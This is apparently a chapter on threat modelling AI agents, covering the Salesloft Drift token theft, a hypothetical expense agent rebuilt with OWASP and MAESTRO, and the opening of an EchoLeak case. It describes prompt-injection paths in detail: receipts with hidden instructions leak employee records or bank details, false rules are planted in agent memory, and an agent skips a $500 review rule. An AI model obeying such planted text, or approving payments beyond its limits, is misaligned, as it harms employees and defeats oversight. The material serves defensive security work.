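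Drift puts a chat window on a company's website. Salesloft advertises AI chat agents that talk to visitors at any hour and guide the conversation to an outcome the customer has chosen. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. Marketing departments seem to have been the typical users, since the customers quoted on Drift's website include a vice-president of marketing, a director of web experience and a director of global campaigns. To connect the agent to Salesforce, a Drift administrator only had to open the settings, choose Salesforce, log in and authorise the connection, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posted its notices about the breach.

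The attackers took the Drift agent's credentials from its vendor and used them to query and copy the data themselves, without going through the agent. They did not manipulate Drift's model, and the investigators' accounts describe no prompt injection. The theft would have worked equally well against a conventional program with the same access.

### From the vendor's code to the customers' records

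Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to investigate. Mandiant found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. During that time they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens for customers' integrations. The Hacker News (2025) reported that, as of early September, investigators still did not know how the attackers had got into the GitHub account.

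Attackers stole customers' data from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group. They queried customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, exported large volumes of data, and then searched it for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues judge that the attackers' main purpose was to collect such credentials, which would mean they wanted the sales records partly as a way into other systems.

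Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 had publicly confirmed that they were affected. Neither figure is a count of the companies that lost data, because the first includes companies whose data the attackers may never have touched and the second omits any that did not disclose the breach.

Salesloft initially said that the breach affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google corrected this on 28 August, reporting that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. It advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

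### How delegated access works

Drift's connection to Salesforce used OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without handing over the password. It works in four steps:

1. A user or administrator signs in to Salesforce and consents to the access that the program requests. Each type of access is a scope.
2. Salesforce issues an access token, which works for a limited time. If the scopes allow it, Salesforce also issues a refresh token, which the program can exchange for a new session when the old one expires.
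3. The vendor stores the tokens on its own servers, next to those of its other customers.
4. The program presents the access token with each request and renews it as needed. Nobody has to sign in again.

A password check or a code sent to a phone protects only the first step. A thief who copies the tokens in the third step starts there, with consent already given. An access token's expiry time offers little protection if the thief also has the refresh token. Salesforce's *Scope Parameter Values* explains that a refresh token lets an app work with the user's data while the user is offline.

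Scopes can also sound narrower than they are. Salesforce's `api` scope gives a program access to the authorising user's account through its programming interfaces, including Bulk API 2.0, which handles large exports. The program can read whatever that user can read, so its access can range from very little to nearly everything, depending on the account. Cloudflare's report of the incident does not name Drift's scopes, but the attackers ran a Bulk API job in Cloudflare's Salesforce tenant, so the token must have carried `api` or the still wider `full`.

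Vendors often encourage customers to choose a powerful account. Backstory, whose product also connects to Salesforce, requires permission to view all data and recommends a system administrator profile. In a guide for another vendor, Planhat, Hammond calls a full administrator the easiest choice, though she lists the minimum permissions for customers who prefer to grant less. Pylon's *What Salesforce integration architecture and permissions do you recommend?* recommends much narrower access. Pylon asks for the `api` and refresh scopes too, but suggests a dedicated user who can access only four types of record: accounts, contacts, users and the organisation. A thief with that user's token would have had the same scopes but could not have read support cases.

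Attackers who use a stolen token also bypass any limits that the vendor built into the agent. If Drift's harness let the agent look up only one visitor at a time, that rule would not have restricted the attackers, because their requests never passed through the harness.

### Why the logs looked normal

In Salesforce's records, the attackers' requests came from an integration that the customer had approved, with a valid token and sufficient permissions. There was no failed password or new user account to trigger an alert. Microsoft (2026) found that activity in this and related campaigns often looked the same as legitimate use. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths Tied to a Year of ShinyHunters* (2026), most Salesforce logging was not built to show what an app does once it has access, which is what matters.

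The attackers' connections still differed from Drift's own in ways that customers could check. Salesloft published a list of the network addresses that Drift uses and told customers to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. The attackers reached Cloudflare's Salesforce environment from rented servers at AWS and DigitalOcean. Some of their requests also carried unusual program names, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". A rule that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's addresses would have blocked the logins from the rented servers, and Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions. They are not a complete defence, because these attackers had been inside Drift's own environment and might have sent their requests from there instead.

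### One security team's questions

Cloudflare published a timeline of the attack to the second, in UTC. The attackers logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce environment at 22:14:08 on 12 August and requested a list of every type of record one second later. Over the next two days, they examined the structure of support cases, counted accounts, contacts and users, and looked up the request limits. They returned on 16 August to count the cases. The next day, they copied the text of the cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds and deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished.

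The export finished too quickly for any analyst to be expected to stop it. But the attackers had been inside for about four and a half days before it began, long enough for someone to notice an unfamiliar address. The attackers deleted the job, but the other logs survived, and Cloudflare used them to reconstruct the attack.

Salesloft cut the connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare on 23 August that it was a victim, and two days later Cloudflare expanded its response into a full investigation. A team in this position has to answer a series of questions, each depending on the previous answer.

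**Were we connected?** Cloudflare was notified, but Elastic, a software company, was not. Elastic knew that it used Drift, so it started its own investigation after the public disclosures of 26 August. Its Salesforce environment was unaffected, but it found one exposed mailbox, which it had connected through Drift Email. Workday, which makes human resources software, also checked which of its vendors used Drift, because a vendor's Salesforce records might contain Workday's data.

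To find out which user Drift connected as, and with which scopes, Salesforce administrators can look up the connected app and the user who authorised it. Larsen and colleagues advise customers to review the Drift connection user's activity, the app's authentications and the log of executed queries, and to ask Salesforce for the exact queries the attackers ran.

**What the token could read.** The token may have been able to read more than the attackers took. Cloudflare concluded that only the text of support cases, including subject lines and contact details, was exposed, and no attachments. But its timeline also lists a query for the names, email addresses and phone numbers of up to 20 active users, so the attackers seem to have read slightly more than that. Other customers had different data exposed through the same agent. Sprout Social, a social media company, reported that business contact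 details were exposed but support case information was not. Whatfix's *Customer Security Notification* lists account notes, including "any shared credentials".

Cloudflare does not ask customers to put keys in support cases, but people trying to fix a fault sometimes paste them in. Its staff wrote tools to scan the cases for known key formats and for strings random enough to be keys. They found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers' programs use to control their Cloudflare services.

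Cloudflare found no suspicious activity connected with the 104 tokens and replaced them all, which it could do because it had issued them. The scan was designed to find Cloudflare's own secrets, so the count leaves out any others that customers might have pasted into their cases, such as an AWS key or a password for their own server. Only the customer could replace those, so Cloudflare told customers to consider anything they had shared in a case compromised.

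The attackers also followed such links between companies. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce environment, they tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but it was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got it, but suggests it may have come from another Drift customer.

### Drawing the reach as a graph

The answers to these questions can be drawn as a graph, with agents, credentials, systems and data as points (nodes) connected by arrows. An arrow from one node to another means that anyone who controls or can read the first can reach the second. Arrows run from an agent to each credential it holds, from a credential to each system it opens, from a system to the data that the credential's permissions allow, and from data to any working credential it contains.

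The agent's reach is the set of nodes that someone can arrive at by following the arrows. To calculate it, start with a set R₀ that contains only the agent, then repeat one step:

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ + every node that an arrow from Rₖ points to

The calculation ends when a step adds no new nodes. Loops do not keep it from ending, because a node already in the set is not added again.

In a hypothetical company, a chat agent has read access to support cases so that it can tell visitors how their requests are progressing. In March, an engineer working on a customer's problem that involved the company's own file storage pasted an AWS access key into the case for a colleague, and the key still works.

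| Step | What the step adds | Why the arrow exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chat agent | Starting point |
| 1 | Salesforce token | The vendor stores it for the agent |
| 2 | Salesforce | The token opens it |
| 3 | Support cases, contacts | The token's user may read both |
| 4 | AWS access key | The engineer pasted it into a case |
| 5 | Cloud account | The key is still active |
| 6 | Customer backups | The key may read the storage that holds them |

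A review of the agent's permissions would end at step 3, with access to two types of Salesforce record. Nobody gave the agent access to AWS, and Salesforce and AWS are connected only by the text of one case, not by a setting in either system.

The team can use the same drawing to compare remedies. Deactivating the key cuts the agent off from the cloud account and the backups, but if another case contains a working key, the path through that key stays open. Removing the token user's permission to read cases cuts off every key in every case at once, but the agent can then no longer report on visitors' requests. If the agent only needs each case's status, the company could let it read that field but not the free text, which would preserve the function and close both paths.

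The best remedy also depends on where the attacker starts. If someone has stolen the token, restricting which network addresses can use it blocks the thief from Salesforce without cutting off the agent. Once the thief has exported the cases, revoking the token or correcting the permissions no longer protects the key, because the thief can read it in the copy. This is why Cloudflare had to replace customers' tokens as well as disconnect Drift. Turning off the chat window would have done neither, because stopping an agent does not revoke its access.

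The graph will lack an arrow for any credential the team doesn't find. Larsen and colleagues suggest searching for "AKIA", the prefix of long-term AWS key identifiers, for Snowflake addresses, for words such as "password" and "secret", and for the company's own login pages. They also recommend TruffleHog, an open-source secret scanner that Cloudflare's attackers also used. These searches will miss a password written in an ordinary sentence that contains none of those words. They will also find keys that expired years ago, so the team should check each credential with its issuer or owner before adding an arrow. It should mark credentials it can't check as possible arrows and count them until someone confirms that they no longer work.

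A list of the places an agent can reach also doesn't show how sensitive the data in each one is. It may include both backups of trivial files and backups of customers' medical records, so the team still has to rank the places by how much damage an attacker could do with access to each.

### What an inventory could and could not have changed

An inventory that recorded Drift's owner, connected systems, scopes and Salesforce user would have let Cloudflare answer the questions about the connection in minutes. Salesloft posted a notice on 20 August, but Cloudflare says it had no indication then that its own environment might be affected. If someone had been checking vendors' notices against an inventory, Cloudflare could have started up to three days earlier. The attackers had finished on 17 August, so an earlier start would not have saved the cases, but it would have shortened the time the attackers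 held customers' working tokens.

Companies with several Drift connections would have benefited more. A company that had listed its Drift Email connection could have revoked it on 20 August, eight days before the news that the theft went beyond Salesforce. The list would also have helped customers who had connected other products with API keys. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but these customers had to revoke each key in the product it belonged to.

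Even a complete customer inventory that listed the token would not have prevented its theft, because the attackers started with the vendor's code and took the tokens from the vendor's servers. The customer could only have made the token less useful to them beforehand, by giving the token's user fewer permissions, restricting the IP addresses it could be used from, and keeping keys out of support cases.

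Changing credentials frequently can also help. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets of its third-party integrations every week. If the attackers already had its Drift token on 8 August, when the thefts from other customers began, a weekly change would have made that token useless before the export on the 17th. But attackers who still had access to Drift's systems could have stolen the replacement too.

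### Later thefts of the same kind

Attackers have repeated the method with other vendors. According to Microsoft, they targeted Gainsight applications in November 2025 and used the applications' connections to query and export records from several customers' Salesforce environments. In June 2026, attackers used the method against Klue, a market intelligence platform.

Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) summarises the account published by Huntress, a security company that lost data through Klue. On 11 June, the attackers entered Klue's systems with a long-dormant API credential, which Klue had created for a prototype integration it later abandoned. They added code that collected customers' OAuth tokens for Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive, SharePoint and other services, and used the tokens to copy sales data. Huntress lost business contacts,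 price quotes and sales messages, but no passwords.

Klue sent customers a general alert on 13 June without saying who was affected. Three days later, Huntress staff began receiving extortion emails. A customer with a list of its Klue connections could have used those three days to check each one. Klue's chief executive, Jason Smith, later confirmed that the intruder had used a legacy credential to obtain the tokens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms via OAuth Tokens*. Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium also confirmed unauthorised access to their Salesforce accounts.

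Sprout Social was affected through Drift in 2025 and again through Klue in 2026. Each vendor holds its own token, so removing one vendor's integration doesn't protect against the theft of another vendor's token. An inventory might have prevented the Klue breach, but only if Klue had kept it, listed the abandoned prototype in it, and made someone responsible for deleting the prototype's credential.

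## An expense agent with no design documents: rebuilding a threat model from a running system

A company that built its own agent has no vendor to ask about it, and if the designers have left, there may be nobody who can explain it. The security team then has to work out from the running system what the agent can do and what could go wrong, which is called retrospective threat modelling. An agent that processes expense claims is a convenient example because a threat model for one already exists.

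### The published threat model

The expense agent is one of three case studies in the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. The agent reads employees' claims and receipts, looks up the company's expense policy, and approves each claim or flags it for a person. To look up the policy, the harness searches a store of documents for passages close in meaning to a question and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval.

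The guide builds on OWASP's general catalogue, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, which lists nine threats to this kind of expense agent. In one, an attacker submits slightly altered fraudulent claims until the agent treats them as normal. In another, a crafted invoice makes the agent export customer records and email them to the attacker. In a third, instructions hidden in a document make the agent put speed ahead of verification. In a fourth, thousands of trivial approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve a large fraudulent payment without reading it. The other five are an agent that gains a more powerful role, an agent that puts processing targets ahead of checks, erased logs, false messages between agents, and a compromised HR agent that awards fraudulent pay rises.

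*Case Studies*, part of a playbook derived from the guide, lists seven more threats. Some can occur without an attacker. The agent may approve a receipt once and flag the same receipt the next time, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. It may also apply an old policy because nobody has updated the stored passages. *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling*, a summary of the guide by the consultancy Elevate, gives the example of a company that stops reimbursing alcohol while its agent keeps approving it. The other threats are claims worded to resemble permitted ones, skipped validation steps, credentials left in a code repository, selective deletion of log entries, and a policy engine that applies the wrong employee's limits.

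In the playbook, the most dangerous finding is a chain of several failures, which *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* traces step by step. The model generates a false rule that claims under $1,000 need no receipt, although the real policy requires receipts above $25. The agent's working notes feed back into the policy search, so later searches can return the false rule. When an employee claims $950 without a receipt, the search returns that rule and the agent approves the payment. The agent calls the approval tool correctly, so a reviewer who checked only the tool calls would see nothing wrong.

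*Case Studies* describes these as plausible scenarios, not real incidents. Several depend on parts that a particular expense agent may not have. The invented rule lasts only one run unless the agent stores its own output where it later looks for policy, and the fraudulent pay rises require a second agent with access to payroll. For a team with a running agent, the published model is therefore most useful as a list of things to look for. The team should record threats by name, because OWASP can use the same number for different threats. T16 is inconsistent model output in the guide's case study, but abuse of protocols between agents in the catalogue.

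### The same agent after its designers have left (an illustration)

Suppose a company with 6,000 employees finds an expense agent in its sign-in records. The agent has processed about 200 claims every working day for more than a year. The two developers who built it have left, and there is no diagram, threat model or registry entry. The company, its figures and its findings are invented to illustrate the method.

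The team can't list everything the agent might do, so it starts with the effects that would matter. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, suggests asking which outcomes are irreversible, costly or regulated, and which would be difficult to detect afterwards. The team settles on four: the company pays money it doesn't owe, employees' personal data reaches someone with no right to it, someone changes a financial record, or nobody can tell who was behind a payment. It then works backwards from each effect to the parts of the system that could cause it. A script that formats the agent's weekly statistics can't cause any of the four, so it can wait.

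To recover those parts, the team reads five kinds of evidence:

- The configuration file names the model and its provider, and limits each run to 25 tool calls.
- The instructions tell the agent to process claims quickly and to send any claim above $500 to a person.
- The tool definitions show five tools. The agent can search the policy, read any employee's record, save a note, decide on the current claim and send an email.
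- The agent's service account has the role of an accounts-payable clerk in the finance system. The role can also change employees' bank details, although none of the tools does so. A copy of the account's key is in a code repository that 400 people can read.
- The traces cover 90 days and about 12,000 runs. In 41 of them, the agent approved a claim between $500 and $1,000 without sending it to anyone.

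Those 41 approvals show why the team needs both the instructions and the traces. The instructions contain a $500 rule, but nothing enforces it. The finance system requires a person's approval only above $1,000. Between the two amounts, the company relies on the model to follow its instructions, and the playbook advises against relying on that for any preventive control.

Software can do some of this recovery. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe running TITO, a scanner they helped build, on the code of an assistant with five tools. In about three seconds, it identified 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and nine threats, including a path from a user's message through the model to a command shell with no permission check. That is a good start for a team with no diagram. But the tool's makers chose the example and did not compare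 the nine threats with a list drawn up by people, so the result doesn't show how many it missed. A code scan also can't find the role that an administrator gave a service account in another system. For a moderately complex agent, TITO produced 204 recommendations, which a team would still have to rank.

### Interviewing the owner and labelling the evidence

The accounts-payable manager inherited the agent and agrees to act as its owner. The team asks her what the agent must never do, who would notice if it stopped, and why it has each permission. She explains that the mailbox accepts claims from outside addresses because new employees and people on leave use their personal accounts. The team would probably have taken this setting for a mistake. She also says that a reviewer checks 5% of approvals every Friday, after payment, and that the agent emails only the person who made the claim.

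Her answers are a different kind of evidence from a setting in the finance system, so the team labels every element "documented", "observed" or "assumed". "Documented" means someone wrote it down, whether or not it is true. "Observed" means the team has seen it in the current settings or in traces. "Assumed" means somebody believes it but nobody has checked.

The team groups the elements by the seven layers of MAESTRO, a threat modelling framework for AI agents that Huang (2025) introduced in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome, but *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems*, in the same playbook, recommends keeping all seven layers even for a single agent.

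| MAESTRO layer | In the expense agent | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | A model hosted by an outside provider | Observed |
| 2. Data operations | Policy passages and the agent's saved notes, in one index | Observed |
| | The policy passages are up to date | Assumed |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The harness, five tools and the 25-call limit | Observed |
| | Claims above $500 go to a person | Documented, but traces contradict it |
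| 4. Deployment infrastructure | A cloud server and the service account | Observed |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | 90 days of traces | Observed |
| | The Friday check of 5% of approvals | Assumed |
| 6. Security and compliance | A $1,000 limit per claim and $40,000 per night on automatic payments | Documented |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Employees, outside senders, reviewers and the bank | Observed |

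Each assumption needs a stated reason, the consequence if it is wrong, a way to check it and a current status, and the playbook's *Templates* has fields for all four. An assumption also has to be specific enough to turn out false, such as "the finance system refuses automatic payment of any claim above $1,000" rather than "the finance system is secure."

### Drawing the flows and the trust boundaries

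The team can now draw the data flow diagram that the designers never left. A claim arrives in the mailbox, and the harness sends it to the model with passages from the policy index. The model replies with tool calls, which the harness carries out. Approved claims go through the finance system to the bank that night.

Outside text crosses a trust boundary when it enters the mailbox, and nothing checks it there. Even an honest employee's claim contains text that a hotel or restaurant wrote. Employees' records cross another boundary when the harness sends them to the model's provider. The service account's requests cross a third boundary when they enter the finance system, which enforces the account's role and, according to its manual, the payment limits.

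Two boundaries are easier to miss because both sides belong to the agent. The first is between the model and the tools. The harness counts tool calls but doesn't check their contents, so the model's output has the full authority of the service account. Leath and Huang report that this kind of missing validation was the most common gap in the dozens of agent codebases they scanned. The second is between the agent's saved notes and the policy search. They share one index, so the search can return a note the model wrote yesterday as if it were company policy.

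Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* notes that a component can be a trusted insider for one process and a potentially malicious outsider for another. The expense agent is one such component. The finance system should trust the agent to report that it has read a receipt, but not to decide whose bank details it may see.

### Listing the threats

At each boundary, the team looks for the six kinds of threat in the STRIDE mnemonic. MAESTRO's layers help the team trace where a threat begins and which other parts of the system it passes through. The team also checks its list of threats against OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, whose broad risk categories range from hijacked goals to rogue agents.

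| Threat to the expense agent | STRIDE | MAESTRO layers | OWASP Top 10 category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a receipt makes the agent email employees' records to an outsider | Information disclosure | 1, 3 | Agent goal hijack |
| The agent saves a false rule and later follows it | Tampering, if someone planted the rule | 1, 2, 3 | Memory and context poisoning |
| Someone copies the service account's key from the repository | Spoofing | 4 | Identity and privilege abuse |
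| An employee uses the agent to obtain a colleague's record | Elevation of privilege | 3, 6, 7 | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Nobody can tell which person was behind an approval | Repudiation | 5, 6 | Identity and privilege abuse |
| A flood of flagged claims keeps reviewers from reading them properly | Denial of service | 5, 7 | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| The agent applies last year's policy | No clear fit | 2 | No clear fit |
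| Identical claims receive different decisions | No clear fit | 1 | No clear fit |

The employee who obtains a colleague's record is exploiting a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The finance system would refuse the request from the employee but accepts it from the agent. The same shared account causes the repudiation problem. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* advises checking whether the law requires individual accountability for financial transactions, as the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act does. Individual accountability would be difficult to show from a log in which one service account approved everything.

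Some of the layer numbers are debatable. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, assigns a threat to the foundation-model layer (layer 1) only if it depends on how the model behaves. This is sensible because nearly every threat to an agent would otherwise end up in layer 1. Under this rule, the malicious receipt belongs in layer 1 because the attack requires the model to follow the text, but the stolen key does not because a thief can use it without the model.

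Leath and Huang argue that STRIDE describes what can go wrong at one component, whereas MAESTRO explains how failures spread between components. The expense agent supports this only in part. A reviewer who puts a trust boundary between the model and the email tool will find the data leak with STRIDE alone. MAESTRO's layers are more useful for the false rule, which starts in the model, passes through the policy index and ends in a payment. STRIDE and the Top 10 help little with the last two threats in the table, because both were written mainly with attackers in mind and these failures can happen without one. The team finds them by comparing the stored policy with the current one and searching the traces for repeated claims.

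The Top 10 does suggest questions that a diagram might not. Straiker's *OWASP just released its first top 10 for agentic AI* describes human-agent trust exploitation as a confident agent misleading its supervisors into approving something they would otherwise have caught. So the team asks what the Friday reviewer sees. If the reviewer sees the agent's explanation, with a quotation from "section 4.2.1" of the policy, they may never open the policy and discover that the section doesn't exist.

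No threat list is complete, and *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identifies threats that the guide leaves out, including harm that arises only when several individually safe agents work together. It also warns that monitoring can cause problems, because cleaning or paraphrasing messages between agents may remove context they need. Neither problem applies to a single expense agent, but both would if finance added a second agent to check the first.

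### When three capabilities meet

The team can do a quicker check before it finishes the diagram. Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta", and the rule of thumb is that no single agent should have all three. The expense agent does, because it can read employee records, takes in receipts that could contain anything, and can send email. Anyone who can send it a receipt can therefore try to get data out.

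Removing any one of the three should break the path, but the team has to check that the one it removed is actually gone. The agent exists to process receipts, so the untrusted content has to stay. Deleting the email tool takes a few minutes, and the finance system can notify claimants with fixed messages instead. However, claimants can also read the agent's reasons for a decision in the finance system. A dishonest employee could submit a receipt with hidden instructions that make the agent include a colleague's bank details in those reasons, and then read them without any email being sent.

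It is better to remove the agent's access to private data. The agent needs the employee's department and spending limit to decide a claim, not their home address or bank account. Narrowing the service account's role would hide the address and bank details from both the model and anyone who stole the account's key.

The rule covers only data theft, so an agent can satisfy it and still do damage. Even without an email tool or access to private records, the expense agent could approve fraudulent claims.

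### Ranking three threats

OpenAI's guide offers three terms for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is close to the reach that the Drift graph traced. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains after the enforced controls. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing an agent can bring about before it needs a separate decision from outside.

This makes the team look for the point where a person or system other than the agent must approve a payment. The Friday check doesn't count because it happens after payment, and neither does a written instruction to the model. The $1,000 limit counts, but it applies to single claims and doesn't restrict how many the agent approves. The first control that stops a series of small wrong payments is the $40,000 nightly limit, which resets the next evening.

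| Threat | Reach | Blast radius | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Everything an accounts-payable clerk can read or change | All 6,000 records, and payments within the finance system's limits | All records copied, and $40,000 a night sent to the thief's accounts |
| Malicious receipt | The five tools | Any employee's record, up to 24 in a run | All 6,000 records sent outside, over 250 emails |
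| False policy rule | The policy index and claim decisions | Wrong approvals of up to $1,000 each | $40,000 a night in wrong payments, mostly to known employees |

The figure of 24 comes from the harness's limit of 25 tool calls. One call has to send the email, which leaves 24 for reading records, so stealing all 6,000 records would take 250 emails (6,000 / 24). The limit slows the attacker down but doesn't stop the theft. Someone might notice, though, because 250 extra emails in a day would more than double the mailbox's normal volume. An attacker who has the key bypasses the harness, so the limit doesn't apply.

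On these measures, the stolen key ranks first. OpenAI defines "maximum completed effect" by what the agent can produce, so applying it to what a thief can do with the agent's credentials stretches the definition, but OpenAI also recommends asking what would happen if someone stole each token. The malicious receipt ranks above the false rule because the company can't recall leaked bank details but can ask employees to repay money. An attacker could also use a malicious receipt to plant a false rule.

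None of the three terms includes likelihood. The false rule ranks last, although it needs no attacker and may already have cost the company money. The team replaces the key that afternoon, then searches the saved notes for anything that looks like a policy.

### Testing the assumptions that matter most

The team has too many assumptions to test them all, so it starts with those that, if wrong, would change the ranking. For example, if the finance system's limits didn't apply to service accounts, every dollar figure would be too low. The team can check this by submitting a $1,001 claim under the agent's role in a test copy of the finance system with the same settings. One attempt is nearly enough, because a conventional program will produce the same result next time.

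The team needs to repeat each test of the model many times. *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* describes a hypothetical prompt that produces the correct policy 99 times out of 100 and an invented one once. At that rate, 20 trials would miss the fault 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), and the team would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The team should also run the malicious-receipt test in a copy of the system with fictitious employees, since a successful attack on the live agent would leak real data.

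A clean result would still be weak evidence, because an attacker can reword the text after each failure. OpenAI's guide recommends tracing the attempt to the affected system and confirming that a boundary limits the outcome. In the test copy, the team can have the harness request a bank account directly, as if the model had already obeyed the receipt. If the narrower role blocks that request, it will do so however the receipt is worded.

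The Friday check does happen, and the reviewer chooses claims at random. If someone submits ten fraudulent claims, the chance that all of them escape a 5% sample is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The check is useful for estimating how often the agent makes mistakes, but it is a poor defence against careful fraud by an employee.

### Modelling only the change

Rebuilding a whole threat model takes time, and an older method avoids it. Irene Michlin, a security consultant, developed incremental threat modelling for teams that have to add a feature to a system nobody has modelled. The team draws the new feature in detail and the existing system only where the feature touches it. The team then looks for threats that the change introduces or makes worse. If it notices an old flaw, it records the flaw as a separate problem and keeps the review focused on the change.

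The method depends on the old parts behaving as they did before. In an agent they may not, because the model can combine a new tool with any of the old ones.

Suppose the team had removed only the email tool and left the record look-up as it was. Finance then asks for a tool that fetches exchange rates from the web. If the tool accepts any web address, instructions in a malicious receipt can make the agent read an employee's record and put the bank details into the address it requests. The look-up, which was harmless while the agent couldn't send data outside, can now leak data although nobody has changed it. A review of the new tool alone could miss this, because the tool seems to carry only the modest threat of a false rate.

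Michlin's method can still work if the team treats the new tool's combinations with existing tools as part of the change. Adding one tool to the existing four creates four new pairs, which is still a small review. OpenAI similarly recommends reviewing each capability alone and in combination. The team could also restrict the new tool to one address and a list of currency codes, which would close the path for all four pairs. The method would need no adjustment if the agent followed a fixed sequence of steps and the exchange rate never reached the model.

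It fails when the change affects how the agent makes every choice. A new model or rewritten instructions may alter how the agent uses everything in the diagram, even though they add no tools or arrows to it. The team can't limit testing to one part, so it has to repeat its behavioural tests across the whole agent.

Leath and Huang's TITO automates something similar to incremental modelling. It compares the threats in a proposed code change with those in the existing version and shows developers only what is new or materially different, so they don't have to read the same findings every time. However, it misses changes that don't pass through the repository, such as a vendor's model update or a wider role in the finance system.

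### What the rebuilt model can and cannot establish

The team can be fairly sure about permissions, paths and missing approvals, because it can read the service account's role, follow the route from a receipt to a payment and confirm that no step needs a person's approval. Anyone with the same access should be able to repeat the work and get the same answer. The team needs access to the configuration and traces, though, which a customer of a closed vendor agent often lacks.

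The developers' original intent is harder to recover. The instructions limit unreviewed approvals to $500, but the finance system allows $1,000. The developers may have raised the limit deliberately and forgotten to update the instructions, or they may never have known about the finance system's setting. Evidence from the running agent can't show which happened. The owner can decide the limit from now on, and the team should record it as a new decision, with her name and the date, rather than as a finding about the old design.

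Traces also can't show everything the agent might do. Suppose the agent never gave one employee's record to another in any of the 12,000 runs. If future claims resemble past ones, the team can be about 95% confident that this happens in fewer than one run in 4,000 (3 / 12,000). The estimate doesn't apply to a receipt written to cause such a disclosure, because the past claims may not have included anything like it. A behaviour model learned from the same traces has the same limitation.

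### Should the agent keep running in the meantime?

A strict security policy would switch off any agent without a design-time threat model until someone had made one. There are good reasons for it. The rebuilt model is incomplete, and the agent could cause harm during the weeks it takes to produce the model. If unmodelled agents are always allowed to keep running, business units also learn that launching first is the fastest way to get approval.

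Without the agent, clerks would have to process 200 claims a day. At six minutes each, that is 20 hours of work, enough for two and a half full-time employees whom the company probably no longer has. Employees would wait longer for their money. Somebody in finance might also build a replacement on a personal account, which the security team would then have to find. OpenAI's guide warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed alternatives, although OpenAI sells agents and has an interest in keeping them running.

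Having a person check every approval is a less safe compromise than it may look. At one minute per claim, the checks would take more than three hours a day, and most of the claims would be fine. Under those conditions, reviewers come to approve claims without reading them, as in OWASP's scenario of trivial requests.

A design-time threat model also protects less than the strict policy implies. Leath and Huang call drift "the real enemy" because developers keep adding tools and editing instructions after the first assessment. A two-year-old model of an agent that has changed a lot may be less accurate than one rebuilt last week. The maximum completed effect is a better basis for the decision than whether anyone modeled threats before launch.

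OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest affected authority during an incident, and the same approach suits an agent under review. The company can replace the key, delete the email tool, give the service account a role without bank details and stop the agent from saving notes. It can also lower the finance system's limit per claim to $500, so that the system enforces the written rule. If the average claim is $110, a normal night's payments come to $22,000, so the nightly limit can fall from $40,000 to $25,000 without delaying many people. Most of this work takes a day, and none of it requires knowing what the developers intended.

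After those changes, the worst outcome the team has identified is $25,000 a night in wrong payments, most of which the company could recover from its own employees. That seems a reasonable risk for a few weeks, provided someone checks every night's approvals against the actual policy. Switching the agent off would be better if the finance system couldn't enforce the limits, or if the only role it offered let the agent change bank details. The team would then also have to revoke the agent's key, because the key would keep working after the agent stopped.

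## EchoLeak and ServiceNow, 2025: threat modelling a vendor's agent from outside

The team that rebuilt the expense agent's threat model could read its instructions, settings and traces. A company that rents an agent usually can't, because the vendor keeps the code and instructions and chooses the model. In 2025, security researchers published findings about two such agents. Microsoft treated the first finding as a flaw and fixed it on its own servers, while ServiceNow treated the second as intended behaviour and left any change to its customers.

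### EchoLeak: a stranger's email and a company's files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, files, Teams chats and the company's internal sites, then adding relevant passages to the model's input. Only employees can ask it questions, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email along with the company's own material.

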